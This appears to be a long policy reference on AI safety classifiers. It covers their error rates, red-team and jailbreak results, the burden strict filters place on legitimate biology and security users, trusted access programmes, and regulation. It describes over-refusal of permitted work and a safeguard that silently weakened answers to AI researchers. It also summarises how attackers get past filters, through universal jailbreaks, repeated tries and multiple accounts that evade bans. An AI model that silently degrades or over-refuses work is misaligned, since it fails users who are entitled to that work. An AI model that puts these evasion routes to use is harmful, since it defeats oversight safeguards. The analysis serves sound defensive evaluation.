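A filter has more chances to make a mistake with AI agents, because they carry out tasks in many steps. If a filter wrongly stopped 0.5% of harmless steps, and its errors were independent, it would interrupt about 22% of harmless 50-step tasks.

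A filter's false positive rate also depends on what it checks. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) tested filters on agents that control robots. Llama Guard wrongly flagged 2.7% of safe tasks when it checked what the robot perceived, but 18.4% when it checked the robot's plan. Another filter's false positive rate fell from 27% to 18% when it received the robot's camera image as well as the plan. The researchers think the image diluted the signs of danger, so the filter flagged fewer harmless tasks but also let attacks through.

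### What the system cards report

Leading developers publish safety scores with each new model, but many of these scores come from tests run without the classifiers. OpenAI ran its main tests of how GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to check that the model behaved well on its own. It chose conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

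Anthropic's July card reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. This rate counts the model's own refusals but not blocks by its classifiers, which lowered its score on the graduate science questions. It therefore understates how often Fable 5 blocks legitimate work. The rate is also an average across seven languages, so it could hide a poor result in one of them.

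Anthropic does report on the classifiers themselves in the September card for Claude Fable 5.1. According to the commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, they caught every harmful example in Anthropic's cybersecurity test. A perfect score may only mean that the test was too easy. If it had 300 examples, the classifiers could still miss about 1% of similar requests.

Anthropic says Fable 5.1 wrongly blocks significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. The company took the test sessions from real traffic and had an AI model decide which were purely defensive, so mistakes by that model would affect the result. To test searches for software flaws, it sampled traffic from its monitoring probes. If the probes selected that traffic, the sample would contain few of the requests they tend to miss.

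### Why scores from different tests do not compare

People disagree about what counts as harmful. More than 1,500 volunteers labelled the texts used to train and test Bielik Guard, and Wróbel and colleagues trained the filter on the percentage of people who considered each text harmful. For testing, they counted a text as harmful if at least 60% of the volunteers did. The same filter would have had different error rates with a different cut-off. The small version had an F1 score of 89 on self-harm but only 63 on hate, probably in part because hate is more subjective.

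Some apparent classifier errors may be mistakes in the labels. Hu had two AI models relabel 150 items, and their labels agreed closely with the original ones overall. On the 25 items from the Aegis test set, however, the models agreed with each other much more than with the official labels.

Differences in policy and training also distort comparisons, as with ShieldGemma's four types of harm and WildGuard's overlapping training data. The share of flags that are correct depends even more on the base rate, which is the share of content that is harmful. Llama Guard 3 8B's average error rates in Hu's balanced test imply that about 93% of its flags were correct, compared with 14% on the Polish requests, mostly because far fewer of those requests were harmful.

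### Which claims a regulator could rely on

The most dependable figure is the share of real traffic that a filter blocks at its current threshold. A company can count blocks without deciding which were correct, and the total is an upper limit on wrong blocks. In the month-long trial of Anthropic's cascade, the limit was 0.05% of exchanges. A filter with a low average may still block a small group, such as biologists, much more often, so a regulator should ask for the figure by subject and language.

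A regulator could also rely on a comparison of two filters if both were tested on the same items under the same policy. Such a test can show that a new filter blocks less legitimate work than the old one, even if the labels are imperfect.

Miss rates are harder to trust because measuring them on ordinary traffic requires someone to read exchanges that the filter allowed. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, a million exchanges would contain only about ten harmful ones. In practice, a miss rate describes performance on a chosen set of harmful examples, so a regulator should know who chose and labelled them and whether the developer trained on them.

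All these figures go out of date. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside test using harmless exam questions, warns that the classifier can change without any change to the model. Updating the main model can also shift the scores of a probe that reads its activations, which can change the probe's false positive rate even if the threshold stays the same. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) counts a probe as damaged if an update at least doubles that rate or cuts it by at least half. A regulator would therefore need new measurements whenever a company changed the classifier or the model.

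## How well do classifiers withstand deliberate attacks?

Skilled attackers can still get past the best classifiers, but a reliable jailbreak is far harder to find on some models than on others. In July 2026, testers estimated that finding a reliable jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5. They found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though they did not try the most powerful kinds of attack.

### Anthropic's red-teaming

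Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers study (Sharma et al., 2025) tested an input classifier and an output classifier together, and the pair held up well in thousands of hours of red-teaming. But it refused 0.38% of real traffic and added 23% to computing costs, which Cunningham and colleagues say made it hard to use commercially. In later testing, Anthropic also found new kinds of attack that defeated it.

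The successor study, from January 2026, compared four versions of the system. Anthropic gave red-teamers eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000 for getting detailed answers. A language model graded each answer against a checklist based on what an unguarded model would write. A jailbreak counted as a high-risk failure if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers.

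| Version | Red-team attempts | High-risk failures | Failures per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (oldest = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output pair | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Single exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

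Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production system. They found one high-risk failure, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak got the system to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Four jailbreaks had gotten the oldest version to answer all eight at that level, and they took an average of 27 hours of work each.

The failure rate of Anthropic's production system is uncertain because the estimate rests on a single failure. If that system were as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, but there would be about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. If it were only as strong as the two-stage cascade, that chance would be nearly 50%. The results are decent evidence that the production system is more robust than the oldest one, but very weak evidence that it is more robust than the cascade that preceded it.

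For the last two versions, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, raised the top reward, and gave red-teamers sample questions with marking guides. This help probably made the newer versions harder to defend, so the comparison may understate the improvement.

The saving in computation is much clearer. The production system's checks use 3.5% as much computing power as the oldest version's. If the oldest version added about 23% to the computation needed to run the model, as in the 2025 study, the production system would add less than 1%.

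The bounty results are also limited evidence of how well the classifiers withstand the most capable attackers. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered despite the two-stage cascade, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that outside experts found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an automated method got past Anthropic's deployed biology classifiers on 92% to 100% of 25 test prompts, while reducing the model's ability by less than 5%.

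Anthropic found that bugs in the software surrounding the classifiers could let attacks through, so testing a classifier on its own can make a service look safer than it is.

### The cost of a jailbreak on four companies' models

Anthropic tested only its own systems. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research non-profit FAR.AI, tested models from four companies with the same attacks. The researchers assembled 1,500 attacks, mostly from publicly known material. A program chose 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer designed the other 500.

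The researchers tested attacks meant to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and explosive weapons, and with cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it succeeded on fewer than half. If an attack passed a second round, they tried it on all 72 requests in the domain. They counted it as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

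| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

Two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks. The results for Fable 5 come from mid-July, after Anthropic trained the stricter classifier that helped end the export controls.

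The dollar figures cover the fees for using the model and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. They also vary greatly with the method of calculation. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's summary, puts the cost at $24 for cyberattacks on Grok. A second calculation by Timm and colleagues, which includes confirming that a jailbreak is reliable and allows for near-duplicates, gives $206. The models stayed in the same order under every variation they tried, so the ranking is more dependable than the prices.

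The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit. The researchers found no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about three in 1,000, and they calculated the cost from that upper limit. The estimate applies to someone searching the same collection of attacks at random, and an expert with a better method might spend much less.

Grok's results were poor except in biology, where neither the random attacks nor the expert ones produced a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, although FAR.AI's summary describes a $58 attack as working in every domain. The random attacks also produced no universal jailbreak in biology on Gemini.

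But the automated grader may have missed some universal jailbreaks. People who checked its work found that it had missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% cut-off. The grader did detect ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3. The results for Anthropic and OpenAI are less doubtful, because human reviewers checked 200 randomly chosen attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and found no successes after rechecking disputed cases.

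The bigger limitation is that the researchers excluded "dynamic" attacks, which adapt to a particular model through repeated trial and error, because these cost too much to run at this scale. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models. They also tested only chat, not AI agents that carry out tasks. The test that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed therefore covers only common, fixed attacks, and FAR.AI proposes it as a minimum standard.

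Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection is fair, particularly since FAR.AI did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate, but it doesn't explain why the same attacks failed on two competitors' models.

Other tests set a lower threshold for a successful attack and find weaknesses in more models. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports that Cisco's researchers got biological weapons information from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates of up to 88%. A chatbot can give a few harmful answers and still have no universal jailbreak as FAR.AI defines it.

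Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers newer models and reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For biological weapons, the chance was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4% for Astra and 5.7% for Neon. Google's newer model still did worse than OpenAI's, but these percentages can't show whether Google has narrowed the gap that FAR.AI found, because Gray Swan and FAR.AI measure different things.

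### Attacks that build up over a conversation

In *Conf-Guard*, Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) tested several filters against attacks that develop over multiple turns. They set each filter's threshold so that it wrongly stopped 5% of harmless conversations, then measured how many attacks still got a harmful answer. Their own system, also called Conf-Guard, combines an existing filter with a measure of how unusual each turn is compared with ordinary conversation.

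| Filter | Attacks written by people | Automated attacks on Gemini | Automated attacks on GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conf-Guard | 19.8% | 10.1% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3Guard | 31.4% | 35.1% | 11.1% |
| WildGuard | 34.9% | 23.6% | 5.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, with earlier turns | 37.2% | 60.6% | 42.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, latest turn only | 40.7% | 22.6% | 22.1% |
| Nemotron Content Safety | 41.9% | 51.4% | 45.7% |
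| HarmBench | 47.7% | 9.6% | 18.8% |

HarmBench was the best filter on one set of attacks and the worst on another, so a test with only one set could easily rank the wrong product first. Llama Guard did slightly better against the human attacks when it was shown the earlier conversation, but much worse against the automated ones. Conf-Guard did best overall, but the comparison overstates its performance because the researchers chose its best version separately for each set of attacks, using data that was not part of the test.

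These filters are much smaller than the systems that protect leading models. Wrongly blocking 5% of harmless conversations would also be unacceptable on most services. Anthropic's production system refused 0.05% of exchanges, and holding these filters to a similar rate would let more attacks through.

### Can anyone guarantee a block rate?

Conf-Guard also comes with a mathematical guarantee. The developer collects attacks on the model and marks where each first produced a harmful answer. To promise that the filter will stop a share γ of attacks in time, the developer takes n known attacks and picks the least strict threshold that stops at least

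(n + 1) × γ

of them before the harmful answer appears. With 60 known attacks and a target of 90%, the filter must stop 55. The chance that it stops the next attack in time is then at least 90%, however good or bad the underlying filter is. A bad filter simply has to stop more harmless conversations to reach the target. Stopping every conversation immediately would satisfy the guarantee too.

The guarantee holds only if the next attack comes from the same mix as the known ones. A new technique breaks that assumption. When Zhang and colleagues tested the system on strategies missing from the known attacks, it still met the target in most cases, but not all. A company could therefore use the method to make an honest promise about familiar attacks, but not about new ones.

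Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove something about a classifier without relying on a sample of attacks. They trained three small classifiers to detect toxic text and examined only the last step, a weighted sum of activations like the one in a simple probe. They recorded the activations for 10,000 toxic texts and drew a box around them, with a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each number in the list. The lowest weighted sum anywhere in the box is

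b + Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ)

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If even this point scores above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box.

All three classifiers failed, despite seemingly good scores on ordinary tests, because each would let through some points inside the box. But these failures aren't necessarily jailbreaks, because a box can contain points that no real text would produce, and the researchers cannot turn a point back into words. Even a pass would have proved little about the largest classifier, because its box contained only 23% of the toxic texts that the researchers had kept back for checking. The approach is mathematically promising, but regulators can't yet use it to determine whether a deployed classifier is safe.

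### Why a 99% block rate is weaker than it sounds

Without a guarantee, companies report how often a classifier blocked attacks in testing. Anthropic said that Fable 5's new classifier blocked the technique Amazon had reported in over 99% of cases. An attacker can try more than once, however. If each try has a 1% chance of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

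1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 100 tries, that is 63%. The chance rises quickly with the number of tries, even for much better filters:

| Share of tries blocked | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Each tenfold cut in the miss rate therefore lets the company withstand about ten times as many attempts at the same risk. On the same assumption, at the rates Gray Swan measured, an attacker would have an even chance of getting a harmful biology answer after about 24 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 on Gemini 4 Neon.

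Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be wrong in either direction. It can exaggerate the danger, because a classifier may block the same message all 100 times an attacker sends it. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts, and one who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it on most requests.

Repeated tries can make an attack much more likely to succeed. Bengio and colleagues, using developers' own figures, found that attackers with ten tries could still get past safeguards against prompt injection, a related kind of attack, about half the time on models released up to July 2025. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 7% per try would produce that result.

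### Why one success may not be enough

The calculation counts one harmful answer as a success for the attacker, but most serious plots would need many. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute says in *State of Jailbreaks* that his team focuses on universal jailbreaks because some harmful processes require many interactions with a model. If a plan needs 20 separate answers and the filter blocks 99% of tries, the attacker would need about 2,000 tries on average, and the company would see about 1,980 blocks.

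To be useful to an attacker, a jailbreak must also produce correct answers. Two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues examined cut Claude Opus 4's score on graduate-level science questions from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. An attacker without expert knowledge might not be able to tell which answers were wrong. But Timm and colleagues cite research showing that this loss of ability shrinks as models improve, and they advise developers not to rely on it for protection.

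Account bans can make repeated attempts much harder. If a company banned an account at its fifth block, an attacker facing a filter that blocks 99% of attempts would have only about a 5% chance of getting even one answer before the ban. The red-teamers who made 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system could keep going because Anthropic had invited them. A stranger who made that many attempts would be much easier to notice.

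But an attacker can open more accounts. With five tries on each of twenty accounts, the attacker is back to the original 100 tries, unless the company can link the accounts. A strict ban would also punish innocent people, because most blocks on an ordinary service are mistakes. A biologist could easily get five blocks in a week. This is a good reason to review an account before banning it, as OpenAI does with some accounts, but reviews give an attacker more time.

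Monitoring helps least against someone who already has a universal jailbreak, because that person may trigger so few blocks that the company doesn't notice. Attackers can also switch to another company's model. FAR.AI describes a race between security staff trying to notice an attacker and the attacker trying to find a model weak enough to break. At Grok's prices in July, the attacker could have won that race cheaply.

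### Layers of defence

Layering safeguards also makes repeated attempts less likely to succeed. If a model's own training stops 90% of attacks and a classifier stops 99%, only 0.1% get past both, provided the two fail independently. An attacker with 100 tries would then have about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with 63% against the classifier alone. If the same attacks tend to defeat both, the second layer adds much less protection.

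Combining safeguards that work in different ways helps. Cunningham and colleagues found that the errors of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than a pair of separate classifiers that used more computation. Timm and colleagues recommend also checking the model's reasoning before it answers, because an attacker may be able to disguise the final answer.

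*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes an early version of the model that rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening when its classifiers were off. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers. The production safeguards would have protected users even before that update, but testers who saw only the finished product would not have noticed that the model itself rarely refused.

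When attackers face only the safeguards built into a model, those safeguards can fail almost every time. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked without changes.

Better defences take sustained work. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although his team still broke every system it tested. He found only a weak relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to jailbreaks, and credits the gains to engineering. Timm and colleagues likewise attribute the strongest results in their tests to more than a year of work on layered defences.

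## What does a stricter classifier cost, and how much harm does it prevent?

A stricter classifier delays legitimate users and keeps some of them from using the best model. Companies have published a few figures on how often that happens. The benefit is much harder to estimate, because people can often switch to another model when one company blocks them. The benefit is probably largest where the strongest models give dangerous help that nobody can get elsewhere, and smallest for routine cyberattacks, which criminals already carry out with cheap open-weight models.

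### Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that sent almost every biology question to a weaker model. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users. It still chose to launch rather than delay the model for weeks or months to build a more precise filter, so that people in other fields could use Fable 5 in the meantime.

Precision is difficult in biology because much legitimate research looks like weapons work. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. The scientists who developed captopril, a blood-pressure drug, first isolated the parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked every question about isolating toxins might stop a poisoner, but it would also have hindered the development of captopril.

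In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. The change mainly helped people asking about lab results, symptoms or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

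The loss to users probably fell by less than 85%. Opus 5 can presumably explain a cholesterol result about as well as Fable 5 can, so a patient whose question went to Opus 5 lost little. A drug designer may lose much more. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes tests in which Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser filters, designed proteins that bind to a chosen target, an early step in making many drugs. Nearly half of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10% to 15% in the field. Fable's filter still blocks that kind of help, so the August change was least useful to the people who could have gained the most from the stronger model.

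Anthropic's announcement gave no miss rate for either version of the classifier, so outsiders can't tell whether more harmful requests now get through. Suppose the launch version caused 10,000 biology fallbacks a day, ten of them for harmful requests. An 85% cut would leave 1,500, which could include all ten harmful requests or none. Anthropic says the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful content, but that could mean a miss rate of 1% or 10%.

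Anthropic has also described the 85% reduction in two ways. In August, it said that all biology-related fallbacks had fallen by 85%. In September, it said that the classifier fired 85% less often on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true if such questions caused nearly all the fallbacks, which is plausible for so broad a filter. If they caused only half, an 85% fall among them would have cut the total by about 43%, and the rest of the reduction would have to come from letting through more of the other requests, including the dual-use ones.

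### Programmers, security staff and AI researchers

At launch, Anthropic said that all of Fable 5's classifiers together triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average (Claburn, 2026, *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*). This rate isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% of exchanges that Anthropic's cascade flagged on Claude Sonnet 4.5, because a session can contain many exchanges. If a classifier stopped one exchange in 1,000 at random, it would interrupt about 5% of 50-exchange sessions. Biologists would have triggered the filter far more often than average.

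Users started complaining about refusals of harmless questions within about a day. More complaints followed when the model returned in July with its retrained cyber classifier. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, which is typical of the coverage, describes users who found coding tasks more restricted and basic biology questions still blocked. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* reports that some sessions stopped mid-task. Complaints are good evidence that a filter makes mistakes but poor evidence of how many, because people whose requests go through have no reason to post about it.

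A better way to measure the loss in performance is to run the same model with strict and loose filters. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long programming tasks, Fable 5.1, which has the strict filters, scored 55.8%, and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. If the filters caused the whole gap, they stopped Fable 5.1 from completing about one in twelve of the tasks it would otherwise have completed, although some of the difference may be chance. On a test of scientific computing, the gap between the newer Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 was under one percentage point, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The loss therefore varies a great deal with the type of work.

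Stricter classifiers hinder security staff more than most programmers. When Anthropic let Fable 5.1 users search source code for vulnerabilities, it estimated that its cyber filters would be triggered about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that reduction came from allowing more types of request, so it does not measure how much more accurate the classifier became. Penetration testers, who attack a client's systems with permission, still get a weaker model. Their requests can look exactly like a criminal's, and the classifier has no access to the contract that makes the work legal. Anthropic also forbids some techniques that it acknowledges defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software, because it thinks they help attackers far more.

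Some costs come from how the blocks work. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so someone else's document can trigger a block. A block moves the conversation to a weaker model until the user switches back, and the same content may then trigger another block. Anthropic also charges for some refusals, including biology ones, even when the model has written nothing. It does this to make coordinated attacks on the classifiers more expensive, and says it charges only in the categories with the fewest false positives. A wrongly blocked researcher may still pay for both the refusal and the weaker model's answer.

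Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that gave users such as AI researchers worse answers to questions about building powerful AI models, without telling them. Fortune (2026) reports that after a backlash, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and admitted that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". A hidden safeguard is worse for legitimate users than an open refusal, because they may rely on the weakened answer instead of looking for help elsewhere. The main attraction of hiding a safeguard is probably that attackers learn less from it.

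### Trusted access

Trusted access reduces the burden on legitimate specialists. In 2025, before Fable, Anthropic exempted some users from its weapons classifiers after manually checking that their organisations were legitimate and had good information security.

| Programme | Who can apply | What they can get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals with a paid account | Looser cyber filters on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, in three tiers |
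| Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program | Life-science professionals | Looser biology filters on Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models |
| OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program | Select institutions with service agreements | A less restricted version of OpenAI's services |

Anthropic replaced a single level of access with the three tiers in October 2026. Tiers let a company match the filter to the job, so someone who tests a firm's website need not get the same help as someone who studies attacks on power stations. Anthropic's programme is also open to people on its cheaper paid plans, though approval for one tier doesn't guarantee access to the strongest model.

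OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers", and it considers an institution's governance, biosafety and security controls before granting access. A large university can document all of these. An independent researcher or a student probably can't, and a small laboratory in a poor country may not even have a service agreement.

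Access also depended on nationality. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, only a set of US organisations could use it, and Anthropic was working with the US government to admit others. A hospital in Kenya may have as good a reason to study a virus as one in Boston, but an American company will find the Kenyan hospital harder to check and may need US government approval to serve it. Privacy rules can exclude other organisations, because Mythos customers must by default let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, although some can avoid this.

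Companies can also let people benefit from a strong model through a limited product, without direct access to the model. Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos 5.2 to scan a customer's code and suggest repairs for a person to review. A small business could use it to fix its own software without passing the checks for unrestricted use. The product would not help a biologist, or a security researcher whose work doesn't fit it.

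*Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone* argues that the loss could be larger. It says Anthropic makes strong claims about biological danger on weak public evidence, and that governments may respond with harsh rules that slow the discovery of new treatments for decades. This is a forecast, and trusted access partly addresses it. But access schemes require someone to decide in advance who does useful research, so they are likely to exclude some people who would have made unexpected discoveries.

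### Where a blocked user can go

A stricter filter on one model prevents harm only if the person it blocks can't get equally good help elsewhere. The simplest alternative is another company's model with a weaker filter. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 far cheaper to jailbreak than Fable 5, so an attacker had little reason to keep trying to jailbreak Fable 5 if Grok 4.5 was good enough.

Open-weight models are a harder problem for regulators, because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's classifiers. Downloaded models keep their refusal training, but FAR.AI's testers got past it at least 98% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A government could order every company in its territory to adopt an excellent filter, but that would not affect copies people already have.

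How much this matters depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the best ones. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation described by Lawfare found it competitive with both on structured cybersecurity tasks, but worse at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. The lag was therefore short for routine work and longer for the difficult work that Fable's cyber filter mainly covers. The UK's AI Security Institute has since warned that open models could soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

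Attackers already use these alternatives. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers were taking software designed for authorised security tests and running it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Resellers offer unauthorised access to a company's model through accounts the buyer doesn't own.

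A stricter classifier still works when access to Fable 5 is resold, because requests sent through a reseller still pass through Fable 5's classifiers. Reselling mainly defeats identity checks and bans, because the company sees the reseller's account, not the buyer's identity, and the buyer can move to another account if that one is banned. Reselling would be most dangerous if the account had trusted access, which comes with looser filters.

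The NCSC also found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, and that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. Nearly everything the agency had seen was preventable with good security practice, such as not leaving a key or an unprotected connection where an attacker can find it. A filter that stops Fable from finding flaws that only top experts could spot would have done little against attacks like these. If it also slowed down staff trying to fix the simple flaws, it could have made matters slightly worse.

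Substitution changes the arithmetic of false positives. In the illustrative service from the start of this reference, a stricter setting caught four more harmful exchanges and wrongly blocked about 45,000 more harmless ones. Suppose that each harmful exchange came from a different attacker, and that each wrong block cost a user five minutes:

| Attackers who get equal help elsewhere | Wrong blocks per attacker actually denied help | User time lost per attacker denied help |
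|---|---|---|
| None | about 11,000 | about 940 hours |
| Half | about 22,500 | about 1,900 hours |
| 90% | about 112,500 | about 9,400 hours |
| 99% | about 1.1 million | about 94,000 hours |

The last figure is roughly 50 years of one person's work. The share of attackers who can switch is therefore as important as the classifier's error rates. A regulator who looks only at the error rates could overestimate the benefit a hundredfold.

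### The case for blocking anyway

The best argument for a strict filter is that some help isn't yet available elsewhere. Anthropic concluded from its own assessments that Fable 5 could give somebody developing a biological weapon capabilities that they could not find anywhere else. If so, that person can't switch to Grok or an open-weight model, and a filter on Fable 5 prevents far more harm than a filter on a model whose help is easy to find elsewhere. The claim would be stronger if independent testers had confirmed it, since Anthropic wants to justify its own restrictions. But Anthropic also loses customers by restricting help with biology, which gives it some reason not to exaggerate.

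The strongest models are also widening their lead in hacking. On 1 December the NCSC reported that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise the AI Security Institute had built, which contained no planted flaw. The NCSC called this "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The autumn's routine attacks are weak evidence of what criminals could do with such models.

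Anthropic's own test results suggest that Mythos 5.2 is only moderately better than the next-best model. It scored 76.3% on one set of hacking scenarios, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. On protein design, the scores were 85.1% and 82.6%. Small gaps in average scores can still matter if the stronger model solves the few hardest problems, which may be the dangerous ones. But because the gaps are small, a company can't protect only its best model. A block on Fable 5.2 would achieve little if Opus 5.5 had no filters.

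Anthropic applies this reasoning in its cyber rules, which aim to let Fable find flaws that other widely available models can find, because defenders benefit from fixing them. A filter that follows this principle should loosen as other models improve. A regulation that listed forbidden tasks would become less useful over time unless someone kept removing items.

Delay is valuable even if other models catch up. If an open-weight model matches Mythos six months later, defenders with trusted access have six months to find and fix the flaws it would have exposed. Defenders seem able to use the time. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that software makers issued patches at record rates over the summer, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. The head start is worth less to organisations that don't install the patches. It is also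 worth less in biology, because human bodies can't be patched like software. Governments would have to use the time to stock vaccines or tighten checks on who can order dangerous DNA.

Companies can further delay open-weight substitutes by making distillation harder, since a developer that copies a model by training on its answers can release the copied abilities without adequate safeguards. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract Fable's reasoning, with no fallback. If these blocks work, open-weight substitutes take longer to appear, which makes all the other filters more useful.

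Added effort also stops some people. An attacker who wants to avoid Fable's filters has to find another model, learn to run it and accept that it may be worse. Skilled groups will manage this easily. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, summarising a year of Anthropic's data on misuse, notes that sophisticated attackers may already choose open-source models to escape monitoring. It also reports that AI has let low-skilled attackers match much more capable ones. Low-skilled attackers therefore have the most to lose from a good filter and may be the most likely to give up, although ready-made attack tools that run on open models make switching easier for them too.

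### Measuring the harm prevented

Companies publish figures on what their filters do. Anthropic's 85% and 60% are reductions in fallbacks and interventions, and a block rate is the share of requests blocked. These figures don't show how many attackers gave up, how many switched to another model, or how many attacks would have succeeded with Fable's help.

Comparing attacks before and after a filter changes would not settle the question either. Anthropic loosened its cyber filter on 1 September 2026, and the NCSC saw attacks rise from September. This is weak evidence that the looser filter caused the rise, because Fable 5.1 is one system among many and the agency pointed to attack software running on cheap open models and resold access. If attacks had instead fallen after Anthropic tightened the filter, that would be equally weak evidence that the stricter filter worked.

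Biological attacks are so rare that a filter could halve the risk for ten years without visibly changing their number. Even a perfect record of attacks would therefore be little help in measuring how much harm the filter prevents.

Researchers could measure some of the intermediate steps instead. They could give volunteers without specialist training a difficult but harmless laboratory task, let some use the strongest model and others only the fallback or an open-weight model, and compare how far each group got. A large difference would mean that blocking the strongest model withholds something valuable. A company could also follow the accounts that its classifier flags for serious misuse and count how many users stop, how many rephrase the request and how many return under another name. Several companies would have to compare their records to find out how many had moved to a competitor.

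## Who decides how strict is strict enough?

No government outside China has set a numerical limit on the mistakes an AI filter may make. The most workable way to set one is probably for a legislature to name the harms and a government technical body to set the permitted error rates on a test, using attacks that developers and outside testers have found.

### Design, performance and outcome rules

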